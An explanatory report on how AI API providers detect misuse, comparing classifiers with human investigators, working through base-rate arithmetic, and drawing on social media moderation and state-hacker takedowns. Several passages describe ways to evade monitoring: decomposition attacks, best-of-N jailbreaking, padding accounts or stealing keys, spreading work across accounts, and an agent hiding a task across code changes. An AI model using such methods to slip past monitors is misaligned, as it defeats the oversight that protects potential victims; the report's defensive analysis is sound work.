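# Human investigators and automated classifiers in policing abuse of AI APIs

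## How abuse of a model API is detected, and why rare abuse is hard to find

A model API lets customers' software send requests to an AI model and receive its outputs. The model runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and a bank's help desk, a programmer's coding tool and a homework app can all use the same one. Almost all of the traffic is ordinary work, but a very small share comes from people who want help with fraud, espionage or weapons, which the providers' terms forbid.

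Providers look for this rare abuse in two ways. Automated classifiers check requests as they arrive, and human investigators work out what a person or group is doing across many requests and accounts. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they make large numbers of mistakes. Investigators can follow a plot for weeks, but only a few plots at a time. Nobody has settled which mix of the two works best against a careful adversary, partly because the worst misuse is so rare that the usual measures of accuracy are misleading.

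### What a provider can see

Each API request gives the provider a prompt, an output and a timestamp. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier outputs in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions, such as when it needs them to enforce its usage policy. Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them.

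Account information also provides clues. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers consumer accounts, lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment information. An archived Anthropic policy adds the IP address (the network address of the connecting machine), a location derived from it and the type of device. These clues are weaker for API traffic, because the connecting machine is usually the customer's server rather than the end user's device.

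The biggest blind spot is the individual users behind a customer's account. If a start-up sells a writing assistant to 40,000 people and runs it all through one API account, the provider sees only one customer. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* likewise leaves the choice to the customer. Customers have some incentive to use identifiers because, under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity can lead to a whole organisation losing access if it has not set them up. With identifiers, OpenAI might suspend only the one user. Even then, a blocked user can get a new identifier by opening a second account if the customer's sign-up process allows it.

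Providers also cannot see what happens off the platform. When Anthropic gave its Claude models the ability to operate a computer in late 2024, its safety staff had to deal with requests as bland as clicking a button on a website. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, points out that the user might be testing an interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The text of the request is the same in both cases. The account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks.

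### One flag through six stages

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. To see how they connect, suppose an account asks a model for code that copies saved passwords from a web browser.

A classifier is an automated system that scores a request, an output or an account for signs of a given kind of misuse. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one kind of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). One of them gives the password request a high score, which is called a flag. A flag may block the request, start a review or do both. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a milder option, in which the company adds instructions that steer the model's answer.

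A case can also begin without a flag. Anthropic takes leads from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Its investigators look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare internal data with outside threat reports, and watch the hacker forums and messaging platforms where abusers might talk.

After a request is flagged, an investigator reads the account's other requests from around the same time. A request for a password-copying tool, for example, is weak evidence of abuse on its own, because security firms write these tools for legitimate tests. But if the same account had asked for a copy of a company's login page a day earlier, and for help sorting 3,000 stolen mailboxes a day later, those two requests would rule out the innocent explanation.

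Attribution means working out which person, group or organisation is behind a set of accounts. Anthropic does this only "where the evidence allows". Its September 2026 report describes a case with plenty of evidence. Investigators reconstructed the work of an actor they labelled GTG-20006, listed more than 20 organisations it had targeted, most of them in Ukraine and Europe, and found that it had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. They judged one operator's methods and choice of targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and their attribution matched public reporting that ties the actor to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Technical skill used to help with such judgements, but Anthropic now considers it an unreliable clue because AI gives lone operators abilities that once required a well-funded team.

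Anthropic disrupts abuse by banning the accounts involved. Other providers describe a process with more steps. OpenAI may first delay a user's streamed responses while it runs extra checks, then block that user's identifier, and finally cut off the organisation. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, emails the customer and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

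Anthropic uses what its investigators learn to improve its automated systems. After analysing 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it updated its classifiers and extended its probes, which are classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text and need very little compute. These changes may make the systems better at detecting the next request for that password tool in a similar context. Where relevant, Anthropic also shares its findings with governments, other threat intelligence teams and the public.

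Anthropic gives no numbers with this list, so it is unclear how many flags reach an investigator or how many investigations started with a flag. Those figures would be the most useful for deciding where to spend money.

### Reviewers are not investigators

Companies often use the term "human review" for two different jobs. A reviewer rules on individual flagged items or appeals, usually in minutes. An investigator reconstructs an actor's whole operation from requests, accounts and outside evidence, usually over days or weeks.

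According to Microsoft's documentation, another AI model normally checks flagged material first, and a Microsoft employee may review it if the automated check's confidence is too low. The employee confirms or corrects the classification under written guidelines. Reviewers can open only prompts and outputs that the system has already flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve them one at a time by request ID, from a secured workstation, with a manager's approval. This design is sensible for protecting customers' privacy, but it would be poorly suited to finding out whether four accounts in three countries belong to the same gang, because that requires searching material that nobody has flagged yet.

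Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes human reviews that audit the automated systems as well as decide edge cases. The company can measure its classifiers against the reviewers' verdicts. Investigators' findings are less useful for this because they come from a few extreme cases, but they can reveal a kind of misuse that no classifier was built to detect.

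In a small company, the same employee might both review flags and investigate operations. Even then, the review workload grows with the number of flags, while the investigative workload depends on how many operations somebody decides to pursue and how long each takes.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

A false positive is legitimate use that the system flags, blocks or bans, and a false negative is misuse that it lets through. Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse. Recall is the share of real misuse that the system flags. Precision depends on the classifier and also heavily on the base rate, meaning how common misuse is in all traffic before any detection.

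*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), the classic treatment of the problem in computer security, opens with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, or 1%. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

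Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 but also raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. He expected the security officer to learn quite quickly to ignore a detector that was wrong so often.

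The problem is probably worse for model APIs. Suppose a provider handles 1 billion exchanges a day, each made up of a prompt and its response. Suppose also that 100 of these exchanges are dangerous, and that the provider's classifiers catch 90 of them while flagging 0.05% of all exchanges. These numbers are invented except for the 0.05% rate, which comes from an Anthropic system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested on production traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

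The classifiers then raise 500,000 flags a day. Recall is 90%, which sounds excellent. Precision is 90 divided by 500,000, or 0.018%: one flag in about 5,600 is real. In general,

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the system flags. Here b is one in 10 million, and it swamps everything else. Raising recall to a perfect 100% lifts precision only to 0.02%. Cutting false positives tenfold helps more, but still leaves precision under 0.2%. For half of the flags to be real, the system could afford only 90 false positives a day, or one in about 11 million exchanges.

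Now put people on it. At five minutes a flag, review takes 2.5 million minutes a day, which is full-time work for about 5,200 people on eight-hour days with no breaks. Each of them would meet a real case roughly once in 58 working days. It is hard to believe they would still be paying attention when it came. (A provider would not really staff it this way. In the Anthropic system a flag means an automatic refusal, which needs no reviewer.)

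Precision would stay low even if the invented figure of 100 dangerous exchanges a day were far too small. If 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught 90% of them within the same 500,000 flags, precision would be only 1.8%.

The true rate of abuse is hard for anyone to know, including providers, because counting false negatives means reading traffic that nothing flagged. Sumers and colleagues considered that both a privacy problem and impractical at this scale. Researchers mostly test monitors against known attacks instead. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate as a key measure, on the reasoning that a provider can stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic. This measure is a fair way to compare two monitors, but a provider would also need the base rate of abuse to work out what share of its own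 flags are real.

### Making the pile smaller

Providers can group flags by account, rank the accounts, and run a second, more careful classifier over the top of the list, instead of reading flags one by one in the order they arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten accounts sent all 100 dangerous exchanges and that the 500,000 flags are spread across 100,000 accounts. Suppose also that ranking puts eight of the ten dangerous accounts in the top 1,000, and that the second classifier clears nine in ten of the harmless accounts there but wrongly clears one of the dangerous ones.

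| What people read each day | Items | Dangerous ones among them | Precision | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every flag, 5 minutes each | 500,000 | 90 exchanges | 0.018% | 5,200 |
| Every flagged account, 10 minutes each | 100,000 | 10 accounts | 0.01% | 2,100 |
| The 1,000 top-ranked accounts, 10 minutes each | 1,000 | 8 accounts | 0.8% | 21 |
| Accounts left after a second classifier, 1 hour each | 106 | 7 accounts | 6.6% | 13 |

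Grouping alone saves labour but slightly lowers precision. It is useful because it provides the input for the ranking. By the last row, 13 people can spend an hour on each account, and about one account in 15 is dangerous. The work is tedious, but a person can do it well. However, three of the ten dangerous accounts never reach a reviewer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those three were doing, and nobody will know that without reviewing them.

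Real systems do versions of all this. Microsoft scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content turns up, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional, with repeated attempts to get around the safeguards as its example of intent. Anthropic's cascade applies the second-classifier idea inside a single exchange: a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and after that 0.05% remains flagged. (That saving is already in the 500,000, so it would be wrong to count it again.)

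Sumers and colleagues give the most informative account of grouping. In their system, a model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens (word fragments). The system then gathers hundreds of summaries, typically from a single user, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm tier and citations to representative exchanges. A reviewer reads the report and, if it looks concerning, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others to guard against an unrepresentative summary.

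Anthropic staff compared the summaries of single exchanges with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm. The team acknowledged that the quality of the user-level reports is harder to measure. The method also flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered. This suggests that it can find kinds of misuse nobody listed in advance.

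Because one alarm is weak evidence about any particular user, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposed "waiting-time policies", under which a defender waits after a first alarm to see what follows. Under OpenAI's somewhat similar rules for GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly crosses a risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. Waiting spares many innocent customers, but it also gives a guilty one enough time to complete a data theft that takes hours.

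### One exchange and one actor

Published error rates nearly always describe single exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, trained their classifiers on labels that mark an entire exchange as harmful or not, and their 0.05% is a share of exchanges. A customer can use such a rate to estimate how often a request will fail, but it is little help in estimating how often an abuse operation will succeed.

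The clearest reason abuse is hard to find is the decomposition attack, which splits a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. Suppose an intruder sends 300 requests, for example to explain an error message, tidy a script, or list the machines that answer on a network. A careful human labeller would correctly mark each one harmless, so a classifier that passes all 300 is credited with 300 true negatives while the break-in goes ahead. Better accuracy on single exchanges cannot fix this, because the classifier already labels each one correctly.

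Showing a monitor more history may not be enough to detect abuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of proposed code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs as they accumulated caught it.

Repetition also distorts the figures. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one gets through. If a classifier stops 99% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, which is a simplification, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. But the attacker also leaves behind about 297 blocked requests, which anyone who looks at the account as a whole will notice.

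Adding up flags by account also harms honest customers. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a firm that sends 2,000 harmless exchanges a day will collect about one false flag a day, or about 20 in a working month. If it works in virology or network security, it will collect far more, because false positives cluster around subjects that resemble misuse. Ranking accounts by their number of flags would put this firm near the top. Ranking by the share of exchanges flagged would help the firm, but it would also let an attacker hide by padding the account with ordinary requests or by stealing a busy company's API key. Ranking therefore has to rely heavily on severity and signs of intent, which are harder to score automatically.

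OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest specialist providers, now both say that checking exchanges one at a time is not enough. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and that the company's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers judged each interaction alone. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument about misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Both companies had a reason to stress this point because they were defending changes to how they handle customers' data, but the arithmetic also supports it.

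Grouping activity by account can miss abuse that is spread across many accounts. Sumers and colleagues typically summarised one user at a time. An operation that divides its work among 40 accounts would produce 40 mild reports, none of which ranks high. To connect the accounts, someone has to look for something they share, such as a payment card, a pattern of active hours or an unusual phrase in the prompts.

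## Social media moderation from 2016 to 2026: hiring, automation and error

Social media companies have struggled with both problems for about a decade: more flags than anyone can read, and networks of accounts that look harmless individually. They hired tens of thousands of people, later replaced many of them with software, and published figures during that time. Those figures are probably the best public evidence on how errors change when software replaces human moderators.

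### Hiring, 2017 to 2021

In May 2017, after several murders had appeared on Facebook's live video service, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would hire 3,000 more people over the next year to review videos and other posts. Ortutay (2017) reported for the Associated Press that 4,500 people already did this work. According to the Reuters story in Fortune, *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017), the new staff would monitor reports of inappropriate material, which made them reviewers rather than investigators.

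That September Facebook disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, linked to a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency, had bought some 3,000 ads over two years, mostly on divisive social issues. More reviewers would probably not have caught this abuse. Facebook responded with still more hiring, telling Congress that it would double its safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. The staff passed 30,000 by that date, and Facebook reported 40,000 in 2021.

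Facebook's figure of 4,500 covered only reviewers, while the 40,000 in "safety and security" also included engineers and policy staff. Facebook put the reviewers alone at about 15,000, so their number had a little more than tripled. Google's count was also broad. In 2019 YouTube wrote that Google had over 10,000 people "detecting, reviewing, and removing content" that broke its guidelines.

### YouTube without its reviewers

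YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos, and human reviewers decide whether to remove them. The reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When many reviewers went home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, YouTube let the software remove videos without human review. It accepted more mistakes because limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check would have left more harmful videos up. April to June 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement.

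| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal totals are in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and MyJoyOnline has the exact appeal counts. The extremism figures and the 161,000 reinstatements come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The 41,000 figure is one-fourth of the first-quarter appeals.

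Removals rose by 87% according to the totals, although YouTube called this "more than double". The first quarter was also a low starting point. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019 (Neowin, 2020), so the rise over a full year was only 27%. The change in accuracy was more striking, as half of all appeals succeeded, up from a quarter.

The appeal rate, however, rose only from 2.7% of removals before the change to 2.9% after it, so a company that watched only this rate would have seen almost no change. One reason may be that YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. Strikes can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, so creators had less reason to appeal a removal that came without one.

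Nobody knows how many removals were wrong in total. The minimum is the 161,000 reinstated videos, or 1.4% of the quarter's removals. If uncontested removals had been wrong as often as contested ones, the total would be about 5.6 million. That is surely too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the range of possible totals is still very wide.

The episode is also a flawed natural experiment because YouTube withdrew human review and made its software less selective at the same time. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy to catch more violations. Some of the extra errors came from the lack of reviewers and some from the less selective software, and the published figures do not separate them.

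Facebook also lost reviewers that spring, but in some areas it made the opposite error. It acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first, and attributed the fall to having fewer reviewers. A shortage of reviewers can therefore cause either false positives or false negatives, depending on what the company lets the software do alone.

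By September 2020 YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as humans (Tubefilter, 2020). The blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's own summary that the machines had "over-censored borderline content".

### Layoffs and language models, 2022 to 2026

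The hiring boom ended in 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and within days dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, said his department lost about 15% of its staff. Reporters learned a week later that the company had also cut some 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, many of whom moderated content.

Better figures came out in January 2024, when Australia's online safety regulator published answers it had demanded from the company, by then called X. Between the takeover and May 2023, trust and safety staff worldwide fell by 30%, to 2,849, and the number of engineers among them fell from 279 to 55. X kept most of the people who read posts but lost four fifths of the engineers who built the tools to find them, though more automation would depend on those tools.

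Meta, Facebook's parent company, let go a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. That figure is for the whole company, not just moderation.

The cuts of 2025 and 2026 are different because the companies now have large language models to do some of the reading. TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk in 2025 while it invested in AI moderation. As Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) relates, the chair of a House of Commons committee found it "deeply concerning" that the company could not show that users would be no less safe. More cuts followed in 2026:

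- In Dublin about 300 jobs were to go, a net figure that allows for 320 new posts, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).
- In Nashville TikTok closed an office and laid off 250 people, moderation staff among them, as reported by Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.
- In Ireland and Spain, TikTok and Meta layoffs together affected hundreds of workers, and some of the work moved elsewhere, according to Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*.

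AI should not be given as the only cause of all this. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that TikTok described the 2026 cuts as a reorganisation around fewer hubs and did not attribute them to automation. The new posts in Dublin also suggest that some of this was reorganisation.

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them by automated means. People still matter to moderation, since as many as 5.6 million of the removals, or about 62,000 a day, could have been videos that the software did not remove. The percentage also excludes every video that a person looked at and decided to keep.

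Meta has been more open about its aim. On 19 March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and use AI systems more widely, while in-house experts handled the nuanced cases, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that by June language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers, and that Meta planned to reach 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. These figures are shares of review work, so they do not mean that Meta dismissed half of its reviewers.

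In Meta's tests, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more real violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* also describes a system that stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. This is evidence that software can handle more than the easy cases. RTÉ reported that Meta wants to use AI in areas where adversaries keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

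Meta's employees describe the change differently. One told the Guardian in November 2026 that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Others said that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to reach anyone who can fix a mistake. One employee kept trying to contact particular teams and found that they no longer existed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

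Both accounts could be true. The 13% improvement is an average, which depends mostly on the most common decisions. If the models do much better on a million routine posts and worse on 10,000 difficult ones in Amharic or Tagalog, the average improves while the employees who handle the difficult posts see worse decisions. Meta's test also compared AI only with reviewers, so it doesn't show how either would compare with an investigator.

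### How many removals are mistakes

On 7 January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes. His figures excluded mass removals of spam. This estimate implies a precision of between 80% and 90%.

Kaplan used the estimate to justify a change of policy. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened some of its rules. It kept scanning automatically for serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but stopped scanning for less serious ones and relied on users to report them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would catch less bad material as a result.

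Meta then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by roughly 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Meta did not explain how it calculated this. A company that halves its removals can halve its mistakes without becoming more accurate. Something like this may have happened, because spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period, and violent content and harassment rose. In Europe, a study by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta had cut moderation on Instagram by 74% during 2025, according to Denmark's ministry of higher education, Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet.

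Precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, is the better measure. Meta began publishing it worldwide in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one action in 11 or 12 was wrong.

Meta prefers to state its errors as a share of all content, and in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) it stressed that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* counts more than 36.5 million such errors on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total. These figures can all be correct, because they differ only in what Meta divides by. AI companies that quote a tiny false-positive rate have the same choice of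 denominator.

Measured error rates also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta calculates precision from samples that people label. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. When Meta improved its reviewers' training in late 2025, the measured share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta thought the rise came from the labelling, so the actual amount of nudity may not have changed. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. This will be cheaper, but if the measurement model makes the same mistakes as the enforcement model, the measurements won't reveal them.

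Human labels can be wrong. In early 2022 Facebook reported a temporary lapse among its human moderators but did not disclose the cause, according to Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022). The article quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that moderation will always involve error and that one question is "which kinds of errors should be preferred".

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required companies to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation since February 2024, as the European Commission explains. At first each company could choose how to present its figures. The first reports on a common template were not due until February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

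In November 2023, Reuters compared the moderator numbers in the first round of reports and found 16,974 at YouTube, 6,125 at TikTok and 2,294 at X. The companies did not all count the same people, so the ranking is more reliable than the ratios between them.

Appeals under the same law give a rough check on the companies' own accuracy claims. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and 30% of them, or about 50 million, were reversed, close to YouTube's 25% in an ordinary quarter. Users can also go to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which takes cases about suspended accounts, removed posts and harmful posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the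 platforms in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People choose which decisions to contest, so neither the 30% nor the 52% is an error rate for moderation as a whole, and both figures mix decisions by people with decisions by software.

### Small teams against covert networks

All of these measures concern single posts or accounts, and an influence operation can pass every one of them. The Russian accounts of 2016 shared patriotic slogans, jokes and complaints about the police. A reviewer who saw one such post would usually have been right to leave it up, because thousands of real Americans were posting the same thing.

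Facebook therefore wrote a conduct rule forbidding "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", in which people use fake accounts together to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. Under this rule Facebook can remove a network even if every post in it is true.

An investigation usually starts from one suspicious account or an outside tip and works outwards. Investigators check whether the same people run several Pages, whether the accounts were opened in batches, whether they are active during office hours in a different time zone from the one they claim, and who pays for the ads. Some of the Russian advertisers had paid in roubles. In 2020 the FBI tipped off Facebook about Peace Data, a sham news outlet that had hired real freelance journalists. The operation had 13 accounts and two Pages on Facebook. A content classifier would probably have found little to flag, because the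 freelancers were writing ordinary articles.

A more recent Iranian operation used "creator" accounts, which posed as political scientists and similar figures, and "amplifier" accounts, which spread what the creators wrote. It began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed it in the last quarter of the year, before it had built a real audience. Even in this successful case, the operation ran for at least some weeks, and perhaps for months.

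These teams are small. Facebook said in 2021 that more than 200people worked on influence operations, including engineers and data scientists as well as investigators. It had about 15,000 reviewers, or around 75 for each member of the group. Between 2017 and 2020 the group took down more than 150 networks, or about three a month. Reviewers handle cases much faster, but one network can matter more than a million spam posts.

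Automated systems can also apply what investigators learn, so a few cases can lead to a very large number of account removals. In 2025 Meta removed 10.9 million accounts tied to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. It described the work as a series of investigations, though nobody examined all 10.9 million accounts by hand.

Investigators also make mistakes. In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts that it thought were fake, including one called "Resisters". This also took down the event page for a protest in Washington against a far-right rally. Real activists had joined as co-hosts and done much of the organising, and they were furious. The accounts were fake, but the operation had involved innocent people, so Facebook could not remove it without harming them too.

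Some operators also learn to avoid leaving evidence that links their accounts. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that began in 2014, typically used each account only once, to post a forged document or article. Facebook found a small part of the operation in 2019. Researchers at the analysis firm Graphika then traced about 2,500 items across some 300 websites, which they could do only because the posts were public.

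### From posts to prompts

Social media companies' precision figures do not carry over to model APIs, because the misuse that worries AI companies most is far rarer. Adult nudity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of material that common and wrongly flags 0.0067% of everything else. Its precision is then 91%, the same as Meta's. Now put it to work on an API where, as in the earlier example, one exchange in 10 million is dangerous. Its precision drops to about 0.13%, or one real case in roughly 750 flags, though nothing about the classifier has changed. (Meta counts views and not posts, so the comparison is loose.)

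API providers also have no equivalent of the users who report abuse on social media. Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained, which leaves about 13 million that somebody reported first. Other users don't see the prompts sent to an API. The victim of a fraud may see a convincing email but will rarely know that a model wrote it, let alone which company's model or which account. Outside groups cannot investigate API traffic as Graphika investigated the influence operation Secondary Infektion, because only the provider holds the records, and under zero data retention even the provider may not keep them.

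Official orders would not fill the gap. Meta (2025) reported 1,965 orders about Facebook from authorities in EU countries, with fraud and hateful conduct among the largest categories. By comparison, Meta was removing millions of items every day in late 2024. Police can also see Facebook posts far more easily than they can see prompts sent to an AI API.

Wrongly suspending an API account can also do more harm than wrongly removing someone's holiday video, because it can stop a company's product for all of its customers. That company may also be paying the provider a great deal. Meta has faced a similar problem with cross-check, a programme that gave selected accounts extra protection from wrongful removal. Its Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's decisions, wanted Meta to separate the accounts it protects for the sake of free expression from those it protects for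 business reasons. Meta agreed to do so where possible but said it could not always separate them cleanly. An AI company that reviews its biggest customers more gently will face the same difficulty.

YouTube's decision to withhold strikes is worth copying. A provider can block a flagged request automatically and still require a person's judgement before the flag counts towards a ban. This would limit the damage from false positives, but it would probably also reduce complaints, so the provider should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of accuracy. To measure accuracy, it would do better to have people label a random sample of blocked requests, as Meta does with removals, where its privacy terms allow them to read such requests.

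Of the methods used in social media moderation, the investigators' method transfers best to AI APIs, and OpenAI and Microsoft have both used it to find and close state-linked accounts. But investigators at an API provider have fewer connections between accounts to follow. The accounts in an influence network have to like, share and follow one another to reach anyone, and each of those actions leaves a link. API accounts used for the same break-in never need to interact on the provider's system, because the operator can combine their outputs on a computer the provider cannot see.

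## OpenAI and Microsoft takedowns of state-linked accounts: what investigators do

An AI company often has little evidence linking one account to another, so its investigators often need clues from outside the company. The first big public case began with such clues. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five hacking groups with ties to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

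### Five groups that Microsoft already knew

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes who the state-linked groups were, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) briefly lists what each one did with the models.

| Microsoft's name for the group | Who Microsoft thinks it is | What it used the models for |
| --- | --- | --- |
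| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Reading up on satellite communication and radar imaging, simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korean hackers | Finding experts on the region, drafting likely phishing emails |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iranian hackers connected to the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, app and web code, ways for malware to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese state-affiliated hackers | Researching companies and security tools, fixing code |
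| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese state-affiliated hackers | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, coding help |

Most of these requests were unremarkable. Salmon Typhoon used the model much as other people use a search engine, and Forest Blizzard's questions about radar could have come from an engineering student. But Crimson Sandstorm asked for an email that would lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built, and Salmon Typhoon asked for code that the model refused to write. A classifier might have flagged those two requests, but probably not the radar questions.

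The investigators started with known threat actors and looked for their accounts. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, including 160 working for states, and kept records of the online identities and servers they used. It collected data on activity from servers it had already linked to the groups and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for abuse on its own platform. If a server that sent phishing emails in October connects to ChatGPT in November, the account is suspicious even if the user is only asking about Python.

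This gets around the base-rate problem. Perhaps one account in a million belongs to a state hacker, but among accounts that connect from a hacker's own server the share is very high, so the content of the request hardly matters. (An address can still mislead, because hackers also route their traffic through machines they have broken into.)

The method only finds groups that somebody is already following. A new group with a new server and email address would match nothing in Microsoft's records. Neither company disclosed how many accounts it had closed or how long the groups had been using them, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be able to stop every instance of such misuse. Neither company found that the models had given the hackers any new kind of attack.

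Google's position is more like Microsoft's than OpenAI's. It publishes threat intelligence reports on misuse of its Gemini models, but it also runs Gmail, Android and a large cloud business, and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for clients. Its investigators can therefore start from a known hacker and check how that hacker uses Gemini. OpenAI mostly sees what people type into its products, and depends on tips, other firms' reports and the open web for the rest.

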